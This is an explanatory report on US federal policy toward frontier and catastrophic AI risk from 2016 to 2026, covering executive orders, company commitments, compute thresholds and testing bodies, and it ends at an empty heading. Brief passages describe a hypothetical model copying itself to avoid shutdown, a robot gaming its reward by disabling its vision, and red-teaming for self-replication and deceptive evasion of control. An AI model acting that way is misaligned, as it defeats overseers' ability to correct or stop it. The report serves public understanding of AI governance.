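# How US Administrations Have Treated Frontier and Catastrophic AI Risk

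## What counts as catastrophic AI risk, and what did the government say about it before 2023?

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or the failure of systems a society depends on. In American policy, the phrase is mostly associated with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached at the time. A frontier model from 2023 is therefore far behind the frontier now. President Joe Biden addressed the subject in an executive order in October 2023 and a national security memorandum in October 2024. President Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025 in the name of AI dominance, then signed his own order on reviewing models before release in June 2026 and reached an accord with six AI companies that September.

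Three kinds of harm recur in the federal documents. Biden's executive order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), includes all three in its definition of a "dual-use foundation model", a broadly capable model that could pose serious risks to security, the economy or public health.

- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. A model coaches someone with no laboratory training through making a contagious virus, and corrects the mistakes that would otherwise have stopped them.
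- Cyberattack. A model finds unknown flaws in the software that runs an electricity grid and writes the code to exploit them, and an attacker blacks out a region in midwinter.
- Loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. A model with access to a company's computers copies itself to machines its operators cannot reach, because a shutdown would keep it from finishing its task.

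The most commonly suspected cause of loss of control is misalignment, a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm, unlike the weapons and cyber cases, which normally involve a malicious person. This probably makes it harder for security agencies, which are built around adversaries, to know how to handle it.

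### What a president can make a company do

A president acting alone cannot make AI companies do much. An executive order instructs officials inside the executive branch to take or stop some action, according to *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025) from Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. It reaches companies only where the president already has some legal power over them. The most important such power here comes from the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry, and demand information from it, for national defence. Biden used the act in 2023 to require reports from AI developers. Even so, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, an entry in AGORA, a public database of AI laws and policies, classes his order as applying mainly to government rather than the private sector.

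They also class Biden's order as defunct. An order lasts only as long as presidents want to keep it, and Trump describes ending this one in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025): "I revoked my predecessor's attempt to paralyze this industry".

A national security memorandum is a presidential directive to agencies on security matters. It has the same reach as an executive order, but parts of it may be secret. Trump signed one in February 2019 on protecting the American advantage in AI. A public order from the same day, the White House's *Maintaining American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), gave his national security adviser 120 days to deliver an action plan under the memorandum. The plan "may be classified in full or in part". Outsiders cannot easily check whether agencies carried out such a plan.

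Agency rules, by contrast, bind companies directly and carry penalties. The Commerce Department's October 2022 limits on exporting advanced AI chips to China are an example. But an agency needs authority from a statute before it can write a rule, it usually has to publish a draft and take comments, and a court can strike the rule down. These constraints make a rule slow to issue, and also slower to undo than an order.

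A company may sign a voluntary commitment or agreement for the sake of its reputation or its relations with a large customer, or because it expects something worse if it refuses. These agreements are only weakly binding, since the company can usually leave when it wants to. The tools a president can use fastest therefore tend to be the least binding on companies.

### The 2016 report on superintelligence

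The Obama White House looked at superintelligence directly and decided to leave it mostly alone. The fullest statement of its view is the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The Council, which coordinates science policy across federal agencies, drew on five public workshops and 161 responses to a request for information. (Superintelligence then meant machines more intelligent than humans. Since 29 September 2026 the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its official word for AI in general, so the older documents need some care.)

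The Council described the fear that a sufficiently intelligent system might design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines far surpassed people. In this scenario, machines that controlled many critical systems could leave "humans no longer in control of their destiny at best and extinct at worst". The Council concluded that these long-term concerns "should have little impact on current policy".

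Part of the reason was that the Council thought general AI, a system as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. It took this to be the consensus among private-sector experts. It also doubted that an intelligence explosion was likely, or even possible, and thought machine intelligence might just as plausibly keep improving gradually after passing the human level.

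The Council's main argument, though, is that the near-term policies government should adopt if the fears are justified "are almost exactly the same policies" it should adopt if they are not. It says that fixing the security, privacy and safety failures already visible, and funding research on the longer-term problems, will build the capacity to handle the extreme case. If this is right, the government can choose its near-term policies without settling whether superintelligence is coming.

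Some people who took the danger seriously made similar arguments. In the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that same month, Baum (2016) argued that the two camps of AI experts had more common ground than they thought, since some actions would address both near and distant threats. President Obama took a similar position in an interview with *Wired*. He said general AI was "a reasonably long way away" and had told his national security team to worry more about near-term security, according to *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016), a post by MIRI, a research institute that works on the risks of advanced AI.

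The Council's argument depends on the danger being far off, because only then do near-term and long-term concerns call for the same policies. HuffPost's *The Future And Artificial Intelligence* objected less to the Council's logic than to its assumption that the long-term concerns were long-term. The objection is a good one. A government that expects dangerous models within a few years will want to know who is training them, to test them before release, and perhaps to be able to stop one. None of that follows from work on privacy or self-driving cars.

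The Council was also more confident that general AI was "at least decades" away than its own evidence justified. It noted that expert estimates ranged from 2030 to centuries away. It cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded thought human-level AI was at least 50 percent likely by 2040, and a review of technology forecasts which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

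Obama had told *Wired* there was "some prudence in thinking about benchmarks" for general intelligence on the horizon. The Council recommended that a federal subcommittee track such milestones and report on them to senior officials. It also wanted industry to keep the government informed of its progress, "including the likelihood of milestones being reached soon". Researchers at the workshops suggested transfer learning as one milestone. For example, a model that learned to translate English into Spanish could apply that knowledge to Chinese and French, or to writing poetry in Russian. Language models of the early 2020s could more or less do this. But the recommendations attached no consequence to reaching a milestone, and industry's part was voluntary.

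The workshops also discussed control of AI systems in the ordinary engineering sense. Several speakers cited "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper whose first author, Dario Amodei, later became chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Its running example is a cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may switch off its own vision, which is a small case of misalignment. The Council held that an AI system "cannot and should not be deployed" without justified confidence that it is safe and controllable. However, it left that judgement to practitioners, and gave AI professionals, safety professionals and their societies the job of building a mature field of AI safety engineering.

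The companion research plan went further. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, listed among its safety problems "goal misspecification", where the goals programmed into a system fail to match the ones its programmers meant. It warned that AI systems might one day be capable of "recursive self-improvement", rewriting much of their own software. For that case it wanted research on several defences:

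- monitors that check whether a system still behaves in line with its designers' original goals
- confinement, to prevent the release of systems "while they are being evaluated"
- ways for a system to infer what its users value
- value frameworks that provably survive self-modification.

This is recognisably the research agenda of people worried about losing control of AI, and it appeared in a federal plan six years before ChatGPT was released. The plan called for research but put no duty on anyone building AI.

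### What the first Trump administration treated as risk

*The National Artificial Intelligence R&D Strategic Plan* (2019), the first Trump administration's update, repeats that paragraph on self-improving systems word for word. It adds a call for methods to make the "creation, evaluation, deployment, and containment of AI" safe and secure, and states that technical solutions to the known safety and security problems "remain elusive".

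The update's list of recent agency work on safety and security includes guidance for automated vehicles, three research programmes on attacks against AI systems, and a Defense Department commitment to lead in "military ethics and AI safety". None of it is aimed at self-modifying systems or at the problem of inferring human values. Copying a paragraph forward takes little effort, so its presence in the update is weak evidence that anyone in the new administration cared much about it.

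Trump's orders are a better guide to his priorities. In the February 2019 order, the main danger is that America loses its lead. The White House set out to protect critical AI technologies from acquisition by "strategic competitors and adversarial nations", to reduce barriers to the use of AI, and to keep the public's trust by protecting civil liberties and privacy. The order treats safety as a way to help adoption. It provides for "safe testing" so that new industries can grow, and for technical standards that make systems less vulnerable to malicious attack. For its own purposes, it defines artificial intelligence as "the full extent of Federal investments in AI", and Trump was not really thinking about private companies' most capable models.

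The second order, the White House's *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government* (December 2020), gave agencies nine principles for their own use of AI. Under one, agencies should maintain mechanisms to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" applications that behave in ways inconsistent with their intended use, wording that comes surprisingly close to the language of loss of control. Agencies also had to list their non-classified uses of AI and fix or retire any that broke the principles.

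For catastrophic risk, the exclusions in Trump's order matter more than its principles. Trump exempted the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, AI in national security systems, AI embedded in common commercial products, and research and development. The order required a benefits office to be able to switch off its software, but did not require the same of a laboratory training the largest model in the world.

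### Biology, cyber and testing in 2021

Biological weapons came up in the work of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body outside the White House that Congress had set up to advise on AI and defence. Groups concerned with catastrophe had tried to reach the commission early. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Human-Compatible AI sent it a joint submission, *Comments on the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Associated Technologies* (2020).

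*Emerging Threats in the AI Era*, the opening chapter of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 final report, said the government was "not prepared to defend the United States" in the coming AI era. It named five threats, including faster cyberattacks and AI-enabled biotechnology. It warned that someone might use AI to help build a pathogen "specifically engineered for lethality", or one that targets people with particular genes. The commissioners recommended giving biosecurity a higher profile within the national security agencies, broadening the National Biodefense Strategy, and warning about foreign collection of Americans' genetic data, above all by the Chinese company BGI. They were mostly concerned with rival states, and their remedies did not address amateurs using chatbots, who dominate later discussion of AI and biology.

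The government's tone on cyber had darkened since 2016. The Obama-era Council had acknowledged that AI would help both attackers and defenders, but it focused on defence, citing an August 2016 contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA in which autonomous systems competed to find and patch software flaws. The commissioners noted that machine-learning tools could already find vulnerabilities, hide malware and attack selectively. They wanted AI-enabled defences across government networks and a joint cyber planning centre, but cautioned that AI "can't defend inherently vulnerable digital infrastructure". Cyber has the most continuous record of the three families of risk, and it leads again in the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the fact sheet for the June 2026 order.

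The most lasting idea from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence may have been about testing. The commission called for dedicated red teams, groups that probe a system for dangerous abilities or failures by "trying to break systems and make them violate rules for appropriate behavior". Because few people had the skills, it suggested sharing them across government. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems* argued that the methods for checking older systems were inadequate and that "an entirely new type" of testing and evaluation was needed. The commission wanted the Defense Department to build its own testing and evaluation methods, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Commerce Department's measurement agency, to supply standards, metrics and tools and keep them up to date.

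This testing was meant to let agencies trust the AI they bought and used. Testing whether a private company's model could help someone build a weapon is a different task, but it needs many of the same people and methods, and the government later assigned it to the Commerce Department.

### How near to absence?

The Biden administration's main statement on AI before 2023, the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, had little to do with catastrophic risk. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published it in October 2022 as a nonbinding white paper with five principles: safe and effective systems, protection from algorithmic discrimination, data privacy, notice and explanation, and a human alternative. The principles concern how automated systems affect people in areas such as hiring, lending, policing and health care. Under the first principle, developers would test their systems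 before deployment, but for harm to the people and communities the systems affect in use. None of the five principles is about weapons of mass destruction, attacks on infrastructure or systems that escape their operators' control. Rights-based critics later argued that this was the right emphasis.

Anyone in government could have read about catastrophic AI risk in government documents before 2023, so "near-absence" is wrong as a description of what officials knew. In 2016, a White House report discussed human extinction, and a federal research plan published the same month asked for work on confinement and value learning. In 2021, a national commission warned of engineered pathogens.

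The 2016 report, the two Trump orders and the Blueprint did not require developers to report dangerous capabilities, set a threshold above which a model would get special attention, or assign an agency to test private models before release. At the end of 2022, a company could train and release the most capable model in the world without telling any federal agency what the model could do. The 2016 report's 23 recommendations include one on autonomous weapons and one on cybersecurity, but none on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

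## Why did the White House take up frontier AI risk in 2023?

In the spring of 2023, the Biden White House went from saying little about frontier models to treating AI as one of its most urgent issues. By the end of October, it had voluntary safety commitments from 15 companies, and Biden had signed an executive order on AI. Officials mostly say that deepfakes, scams and voice cloning alarmed them, so it is slightly puzzling that the first promise they got from the companies covered bioweapons and self-replicating models.

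### March to October

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, along with an account of its safety testing. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) states that more than 50 outside experts, in fields including biological risk, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, tested early versions of the model. According to *Large Language Model Safety* (2024), a survey of the field, some of this work explored whether GPT-4 could give useful information to someone trying to develop, acquire or disperse unconventional weapons. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without human help.

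The results were fairly mild and did not prove that catastrophe was near. The Center concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating on its own. Its hacking abilities were not vastly better than those of earlier models, though it could make some steps of an attack cheaper, such as tricking people into handing over access. With its safeguards removed, it gave more detailed guidance on harmful activities.

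Later that month the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, signed it. The institute wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree quickly, but Biden never proposed a pause.

Around the same time, Arati Prabhakar, Biden's science adviser, arranged for Biden to see ChatGPT demonstrated in the Oval Office. It turned a Supreme Court dispute between New Jersey and Delaware into a Bruce Springsteen song. *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities* (Ambrose, 2023) reported that Biden discussed AI privately with his council of science advisers on 4 April. By June, senior officials had been meeting about AI two or three times a week since the spring, according to Diamond's CNN report, *From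 ChatGPT to executive orders*.

On 4 May Vice President Kamala Harris met the chief executives of four companies: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google. The national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, and the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, also attended, according to the White House (2023). Biden dropped in and told the executives that AI had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to MeriTalk's *White House Convenes Tech CEOs, Scolds on AI Responsibility*. The White House asked the companies to come back in a month with ideas for rules.

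The administration gave catastrophe little prominence in its public case for the meeting. In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), held the evening before, a senior official listed the main risks. Under safety and security she named autonomous vehicles and cybersecurity, then moved on to bias, surveillance, deepfakes and lost jobs. She did not mention bioweapons, extinction or loss of control, even though a reporter had asked about AI going "haywire". She did say that reducing present harms would "provide the basis for effective responses" to much more powerful technologies. The Obama-era report from 2016 made roughly the same argument.

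On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei signed it less than four weeks after visiting the White House.

In June Biden met AI researchers and advocates in San Francisco. He also asked Barack Obama to advise his staff on AI policy, according to NBC News reporting relayed by TheBlaze. Ben Buchanan, a former Georgetown professor who had joined the White House in 2021, became special adviser on AI that month, according to Washington AI Network's *Exclusive Interview White House Special Advisor for AI Ben Buchanan* (2024). The companies made their commitments in July and September. Biden reviewed the draft executive order with his aides on 26 October, in a meeting scheduled for half an hour that lasted 70 minutes,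 and signed it four days later.

### What the officials said had persuaded them

Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, led the White House's work on AI. His background was in domestic policy, and he had spent years on children's privacy and the harms of social media. He gave two interviews for *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a Politico profile that is the best account of his thinking at the time. Reed said that a spring meeting with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, had hardened his view of generative AI. Harris and his colleagues at the Center for Humane Technology warned him that chatbots would soon exploit holes in computer code instantly and copy a voice from three seconds of speech. The meeting mainly left Reed afraid that people would no longer be able to tell what was real. He said the White House did worry about do-it-yourself bioweapons, but "we're just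 as worried about what scammers can do".

He gave a similar account after leaving office, in Sidecar's podcast interview *From White House Strategy to Youth Safety Tools*. He said deepfakes "scared the heck out of" Biden because governments and societies run on trust. Prabhakar told Steven Levy of *Wired*, in a 2024 interview reproduced by the newsletter Ben's Bites, that the main change in Biden after the demonstration was "his sense of urgency". Jeff Zients, who became chief of staff in February 2023, also saw AI as urgent and told CNN, "You've got to measure time in weeks".

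In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, recorded in late 2025, Buchanan says that a 2020 paper by Amodei and others convinced him of scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves quite predictably as developers use more computing power. If these laws hold, officials can expect more capable models before anyone has built them. Buchanan and a few colleagues brought this belief into the White House in 2021, where he says Sullivan "gave us a lot of rope", and they spent two years working to limit China's access to advanced chips.

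The October 2022 chip controls, which came a month before ChatGPT, support Buchanan's account, though he has an obvious interest in having been right early. Reed, who worked in a different part of the White House, also supports it. He told Sidecar that some colleagues had worried about AI in advance, particularly about national security, but "most of us didn't see it coming".

The press anecdotes are less useful. *Biden signing new AI order requiring agencies and tech industry* (Boak and O'Brien, 2023) includes Reed's account of watching a *Mission: Impossible* film with Biden at Camp David, in which the villain is a rogue AI. The film came out in July, when the White House had already been working on AI for months. The Politico profile describes an unnamed participant in a summer cabinet meeting asking ChatGPT to make a bioweapon, without success. *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington's Latest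 Security Obsession* (Bloomberg Law, 2024) reports that Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, brought White House officials a box of test tubes containing the ingredients for a potential pandemic, from a recipe a chatbot had given him. That briefing had happened by August 2024, but the date is too imprecise to treat it as a cause of the turn in 2023.

### The voluntary commitments

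On 21 July Biden announced that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had agreed to eight commitments, and said they had a "fundamental obligation" to make safe products, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined on 12 September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple signed in July 2024.

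The table summarises the text of the July agreement, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The scores are averages across all 16 companies from Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

| Commitment | What the companies promised | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models internally and with outside experts, for biological, chemical, radiological and cyber risks, control of physical systems, self-replication and societal harms such as bias | 35% |
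| 2. Information sharing | Set up or join a forum on safety standards, and work toward sharing information on dangerous capabilities with companies and governments | 53% |
| 3. Security of model weights | Restrict access to unreleased weights, store them securely and watch for insider threats | 23% |
| 4. Outside reports of flaws | Offer bounties or prizes to people who find unsafe behaviour or vulnerabilities | 34% |
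| 5. Marking AI content | Develop watermarks or other ways to identify AI-made audio and images | 92% |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish each significant new model's capabilities, limits and safety evaluations | 64% |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Study bias and privacy, protect children and advance safety research | 55% |
| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI work on problems such as cancer and climate change, and public education | 35% |

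Commitments 1, 2, 3 and 6 matter most for catastrophic risk. The first names the dangers directly. The third concerns the security of a model's weights, the trained parameters that make it work. A thief who copies them can run the model without the company's safeguards. The sixth covers disclosure of tests for dangerous capabilities, but only as far as a company can disclose them responsibly. None of the eight requires a company to withhold a model that does badly in its tests.

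The scope was also narrow. Where the July text mentions particular models, it covers only those "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier", so GPT-4 was exempt. A company some way behind OpenAI could have signed without having any model in scope. The September version fixed this by covering models more powerful than the signing company's current best model.

### Did the companies keep their word?

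Wang and colleagues turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, based on what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76% of the time, and the whole team settled the rest. The average company scored 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%, and Apple scored lowest with 13%. The July signatories averaged 69% and the September signatories 45%.

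Results on the catastrophic-risk items were worse than the overall average suggests. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming covered every risk on the list. They were also the only two to get credit for sharing non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute, a testing body in the Commerce Department, examine their models. Five of the 16 companies got credit for publishing safety evaluations. For model-weight security, the paper gives an average of 17% in its abstract and 23% in its results. The whole difference comes from Palantir, which scores zero in the introduction and full marks in the detailed table.

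A low score does not prove that a company broke its commitments. Only the sixth commitment required publication, and a company might have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. High scores can also mislead. For example, many companies got full marks for watermarking because they made no audio or image models. The scores also can't show what a company would have done without the commitments. Wang and colleagues summarise an earlier check by Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review*, based on answers from six of the first seven signatories. She found progress on red-teaming and watermarking, but less progress on information sharing and public reporting.

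In June 2023 a senior official told CNN that the government would use "appropriate methods to ensure companies live up to these commitments", but Wang and colleagues found that the government had created no mechanism for monitoring them. The commitments still outlasted Biden's executive order, since Trump's revocation of the order did not affect them. The September 2026 accord is another voluntary pledge.

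### Why then, and why frontier risk?

ChatGPT best explains the timing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House science official, told CNN that its effect was to "democratize the fear", after which Congress and the White House "went into high gear". New evidence of dangerous capability is a much weaker explanation. OpenAI's own tests had found little alarming, and Reed, Prabhakar and Buchanan say that chatbots, fakes and scaling laws changed minds, rather than those tests.

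The earlier interest in national security better explains why frontier models got special attention. If computing power drives capability, the next, larger model is the one to worry about, and the commitments cover exactly those models. Still, Buchanan's group did not start out with catastrophe in mind. He says the case for the chip controls rested on uses such as nuclear weapons and codebreaking, and did not depend on believing in very powerful AI. His worry in office was also about misuse. According to its summary, his Geopolitics Decanted interview, *All Things AI*, explains why "Terminator AIs" are not coming to kill us but evil people using AI might.

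Company lobbying probably did more to shape the commitments than to make the White House take up frontier AI risk. AI was already a priority in the West Wing by early April, a month before the four chief executives arrived. Reed was also unlikely to favor the industry, since he had co-written a 2020 essay that called its leaders irresponsible and proposed repealing their legal immunity for what users post. But his office drafted the commitments with the companies, and he told Sidecar that they were "eager" to sign. The red-teaming list closely follows the topics OpenAI had already tested GPT-4 for (weapons, cyberattack, interaction with other systems, self-replication and bias), so promising to keep testing for them required very little change from OpenAI.

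Outside advocates had mixed success. Tristan Harris had unusually good access because Reed had helped set up the Center for Humane Technology in 2018. After Biden's San Francisco meeting, Harris told NPR (2023) that many people inside AI companies did not know how to manage even existing systems safely. Labour and civil rights groups pushed the White House to focus on present harms instead. Fortune (2023) reported on advisers funded by Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with long-term AI risk, but these were in Senate offices rather than the White House. The two famous public statements probably had less influence than their fame suggests. The White House ignored the March letter's main request, and the companies already had instructions to propose rules when the extinction statement appeared. The extinction statement may have made it easier to include self-replication in a White House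 document in July, but none of the three officials credits it with that.

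## What did the 2023 executive order and the 2024 memorandum require of frontier AI?

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023, made part of the companies' voluntary promises compulsory. Developers of the largest models had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, their security and the results of their safety tests. They did not have to run tests, get permission to train or release a model, or hold back a model that tested badly. Biden's national security memorandum of October 2024 directed several agencies to test frontier models, but only with the developers' consent.

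### Which models did the order cover?

The order defines a dual-use foundation model mostly by what it can do. According to the official text, the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally by self-supervision (predicting parts of the data, such as the next word, without human labels)
- has at least tens of billions of parameters
- works across a wide range of contexts
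- performs very well, or "could be easily modified" to do so, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

The order's examples of such tasks are helping non-experts make CBRN weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception or obfuscation. A model with safeguards against these uses still meets the definition, which is sensible because someone who stole the weights could remove the safeguards.

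A definition like this is hard to apply before training, when nobody knows what the model will be able to do. For the reporting duty, Biden therefore relied on computing power, which a company can estimate in advance. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the duty applied to:

- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), where an operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as one multiplication
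- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, with more than 10^23 operations
- any cluster of machines in a single data centre, linked at more than 100 gigabits per second, with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second for training AI.

A cluster exactly at the threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would perform 10^26 operations, the general threshold for models, in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the speed of an Nvidia A100 chip as 312 trillion operations per second, so the cluster would need about 320,000 of them. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a month is a more realistic time. A company that owned such a cluster could still train a reportable model fairly quickly, and the government wanted to know where the cluster was.

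### What did companies have to report?

Biden gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring information from companies that were developing such models or showed an intent to. They had to describe:

- their current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they protected those
- the results of red-teaming, and anything the company had done in response.

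The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing real or virtual events, and self-replication. This list is close to the one in the July 2023 commitments, and Roll Call's *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data* (2023) describes the order as codifying them. But a company that had run no tests had no results to report. Heim and Koessler think the duty still pushed companies to test, because none would want to look irresponsible to a regulator. That is plausible for a handful of famous companies, but the pressure would probably be weaker on an obscure one.

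The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, which presidents have used routinely. Trump invoked it during the COVID-19 pandemic to restrict exports of medical goods and increase production of critical supplies, according to Roll Call. Biden relied on a milder power in the act, which lets the government gather information about the industries that support national defence. In its later draft rule, the Commerce Department argued that arms makers and cybersecurity firms would depend on dual-use foundation models. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were building them, whether the models were reliable and secure, and what an adversary or terrorist could do with them.

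The argument is a little strained, since a test for self-replication is only loosely related to the supply of military equipment. But the act counts homeland security as part of national defence, and it lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". The bigger limitation is that the president cannot use this power to forbid anything.

Because foreign developers could rent American computers, Biden used emergency economic powers to tell the Commerce Department to propose a rule for cloud companies. The companies would have to report the identity of any foreign customer who trained a model large enough to be useful for malicious cyber activity, provisionally defined as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. They would also have to get the same information from foreign firms that resold their services.

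### A worked example

Anyone who knows a model's size and how much data it was trained on can estimate its training compute, the total number of operations used in training. The usual rule of thumb for language models is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a chunk of text, typically a short word or part of a longer one. The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter that training requires for each token. Making a prediction takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations.

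Take a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25

This is a little over a third of 10^26, so the developer would not have had to report the model under the general threshold. The model would have been well over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens comes to 1.2 × 10^26 operations, which is over both thresholds.

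The reporting threshold for biology models was much lower. Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens of protein sequences takes about 1.2 × 10^23 operations. Its developer would have had to report it, even though that is about 1/800 of the general threshold and the model is arguably too small to meet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model.

The way a company counts operations can determine whether a model near the reporting threshold falls above or below it. Engineers often count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, and a company that did so could have reported the trillion-parameter model at 6 × 10^25, below the threshold. The Commerce Department's draft rule closed this gap by counting the pair as two operations.

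Biden's general threshold was aimed at future models. Heim and Koessler found that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26 operations by July 2024, though an outside estimate put one biology model over the lower threshold for such models. They also found that the computing power used in training was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the successor to the 400-billion-parameter model would cross 10^26 in about nine months.

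### Is computing power the right test?

Critics of compute thresholds mostly object that computing power is a poor guide to danger. The AI researcher Sara Hooker, quoted in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), argues that "the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She expects that fixed thresholds will not reduce risk.

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds but accept much of this. Training a model with more computing power tends to make it better at predicting its training data, which tends to make it more capable, and more capable models tend to pose more risk. These relationships are loose, so they call training compute a "very crude proxy for risk". A model's risk also depends on how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

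Heim and Koessler reply that a threshold should only determine which models get a closer look. Computing power has some practical advantages for this purpose. A company can calculate it easily before training begins, a cloud provider can check the figure without seeing the model, and small developers are automatically exempt because they cannot afford that much computing. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them before the model exists. Heim and Koessler would therefore use the threshold to decide who must report and evaluate, and the evaluations to decide what safeguards a model needs.

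Researchers can also make a finished model more capable without a bigger training run, by fine-tuning it or giving it tools. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such work can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. With a fivefold gain, the 400-billion-parameter model would perform like one trained with compute well above the threshold. The extra training usually uses only about 1% as much compute as the original run, so adding it to the total, as the Commerce Department's draft rule did, hardly changes the figure.

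A developer can also let a model compute for longer on each answer. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that this "threatens to break" the whole approach, because a model below the threshold could then match one above it. Counting the extra computing would not easily solve this, because the total would depend on how each customer used the model. However, the gains from longer computing often flatten out, and a model at the level of GPT-4 might not make good use of 100,000 times more computing per answer.

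This is the most serious objection because it affects even a modest reporting duty. The government would not learn of a dangerous model below the threshold. Even so, *Beyond Training* (2026) considers existing thresholds useful for a first screening, though it criticises them for ignoring computing done after training.

Any fixed threshold also becomes outdated, and it is not obvious whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training methods make smaller runs more dangerous, which is a reason to lower it, but cheaper computing allows more and more developers to cross it, which is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast 7 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2025, 24 by the end of 2026 and 81 by the end of 2028, with a 90% range of 45 to 148 for the last figure. Biden anticipated some of this and told the Commerce Department to update the thresholds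 regularly.

The threshold seems reasonable for deciding which companies must report, which is how Biden used it. Reporting costs very little for a company that can afford such a large training run, so it does not matter much if the rule also covers some harmless models. The threshold would have been a bad basis for banning models or for declaring smaller ones safe.

### The AI Safety Institute

The order gave the Commerce Department a lot of technical work, and the department created the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) to do much of it. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute in a speech at the AI Safety Summit in Britain on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed the order, according to Rappler's *US to launch AI safety institute*. She told the academics and company staff in the audience that she would need their help.

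AISI sat inside NIST, which has little experience regulating companies. The Commerce Department's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) tasked it with developing standards for the safety, security and testing of models, as well as ways to authenticate AI-made content, and with providing places for researchers to test for emerging risks. It was also to work with its British counterpart. Raimondo later named Elizabeth Kelly its first director and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, according to the Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Key Executive Leadership*.

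The institute could not compel a company to hand over a model, so it depended on agreements like the ones it signed with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### Who would test what?

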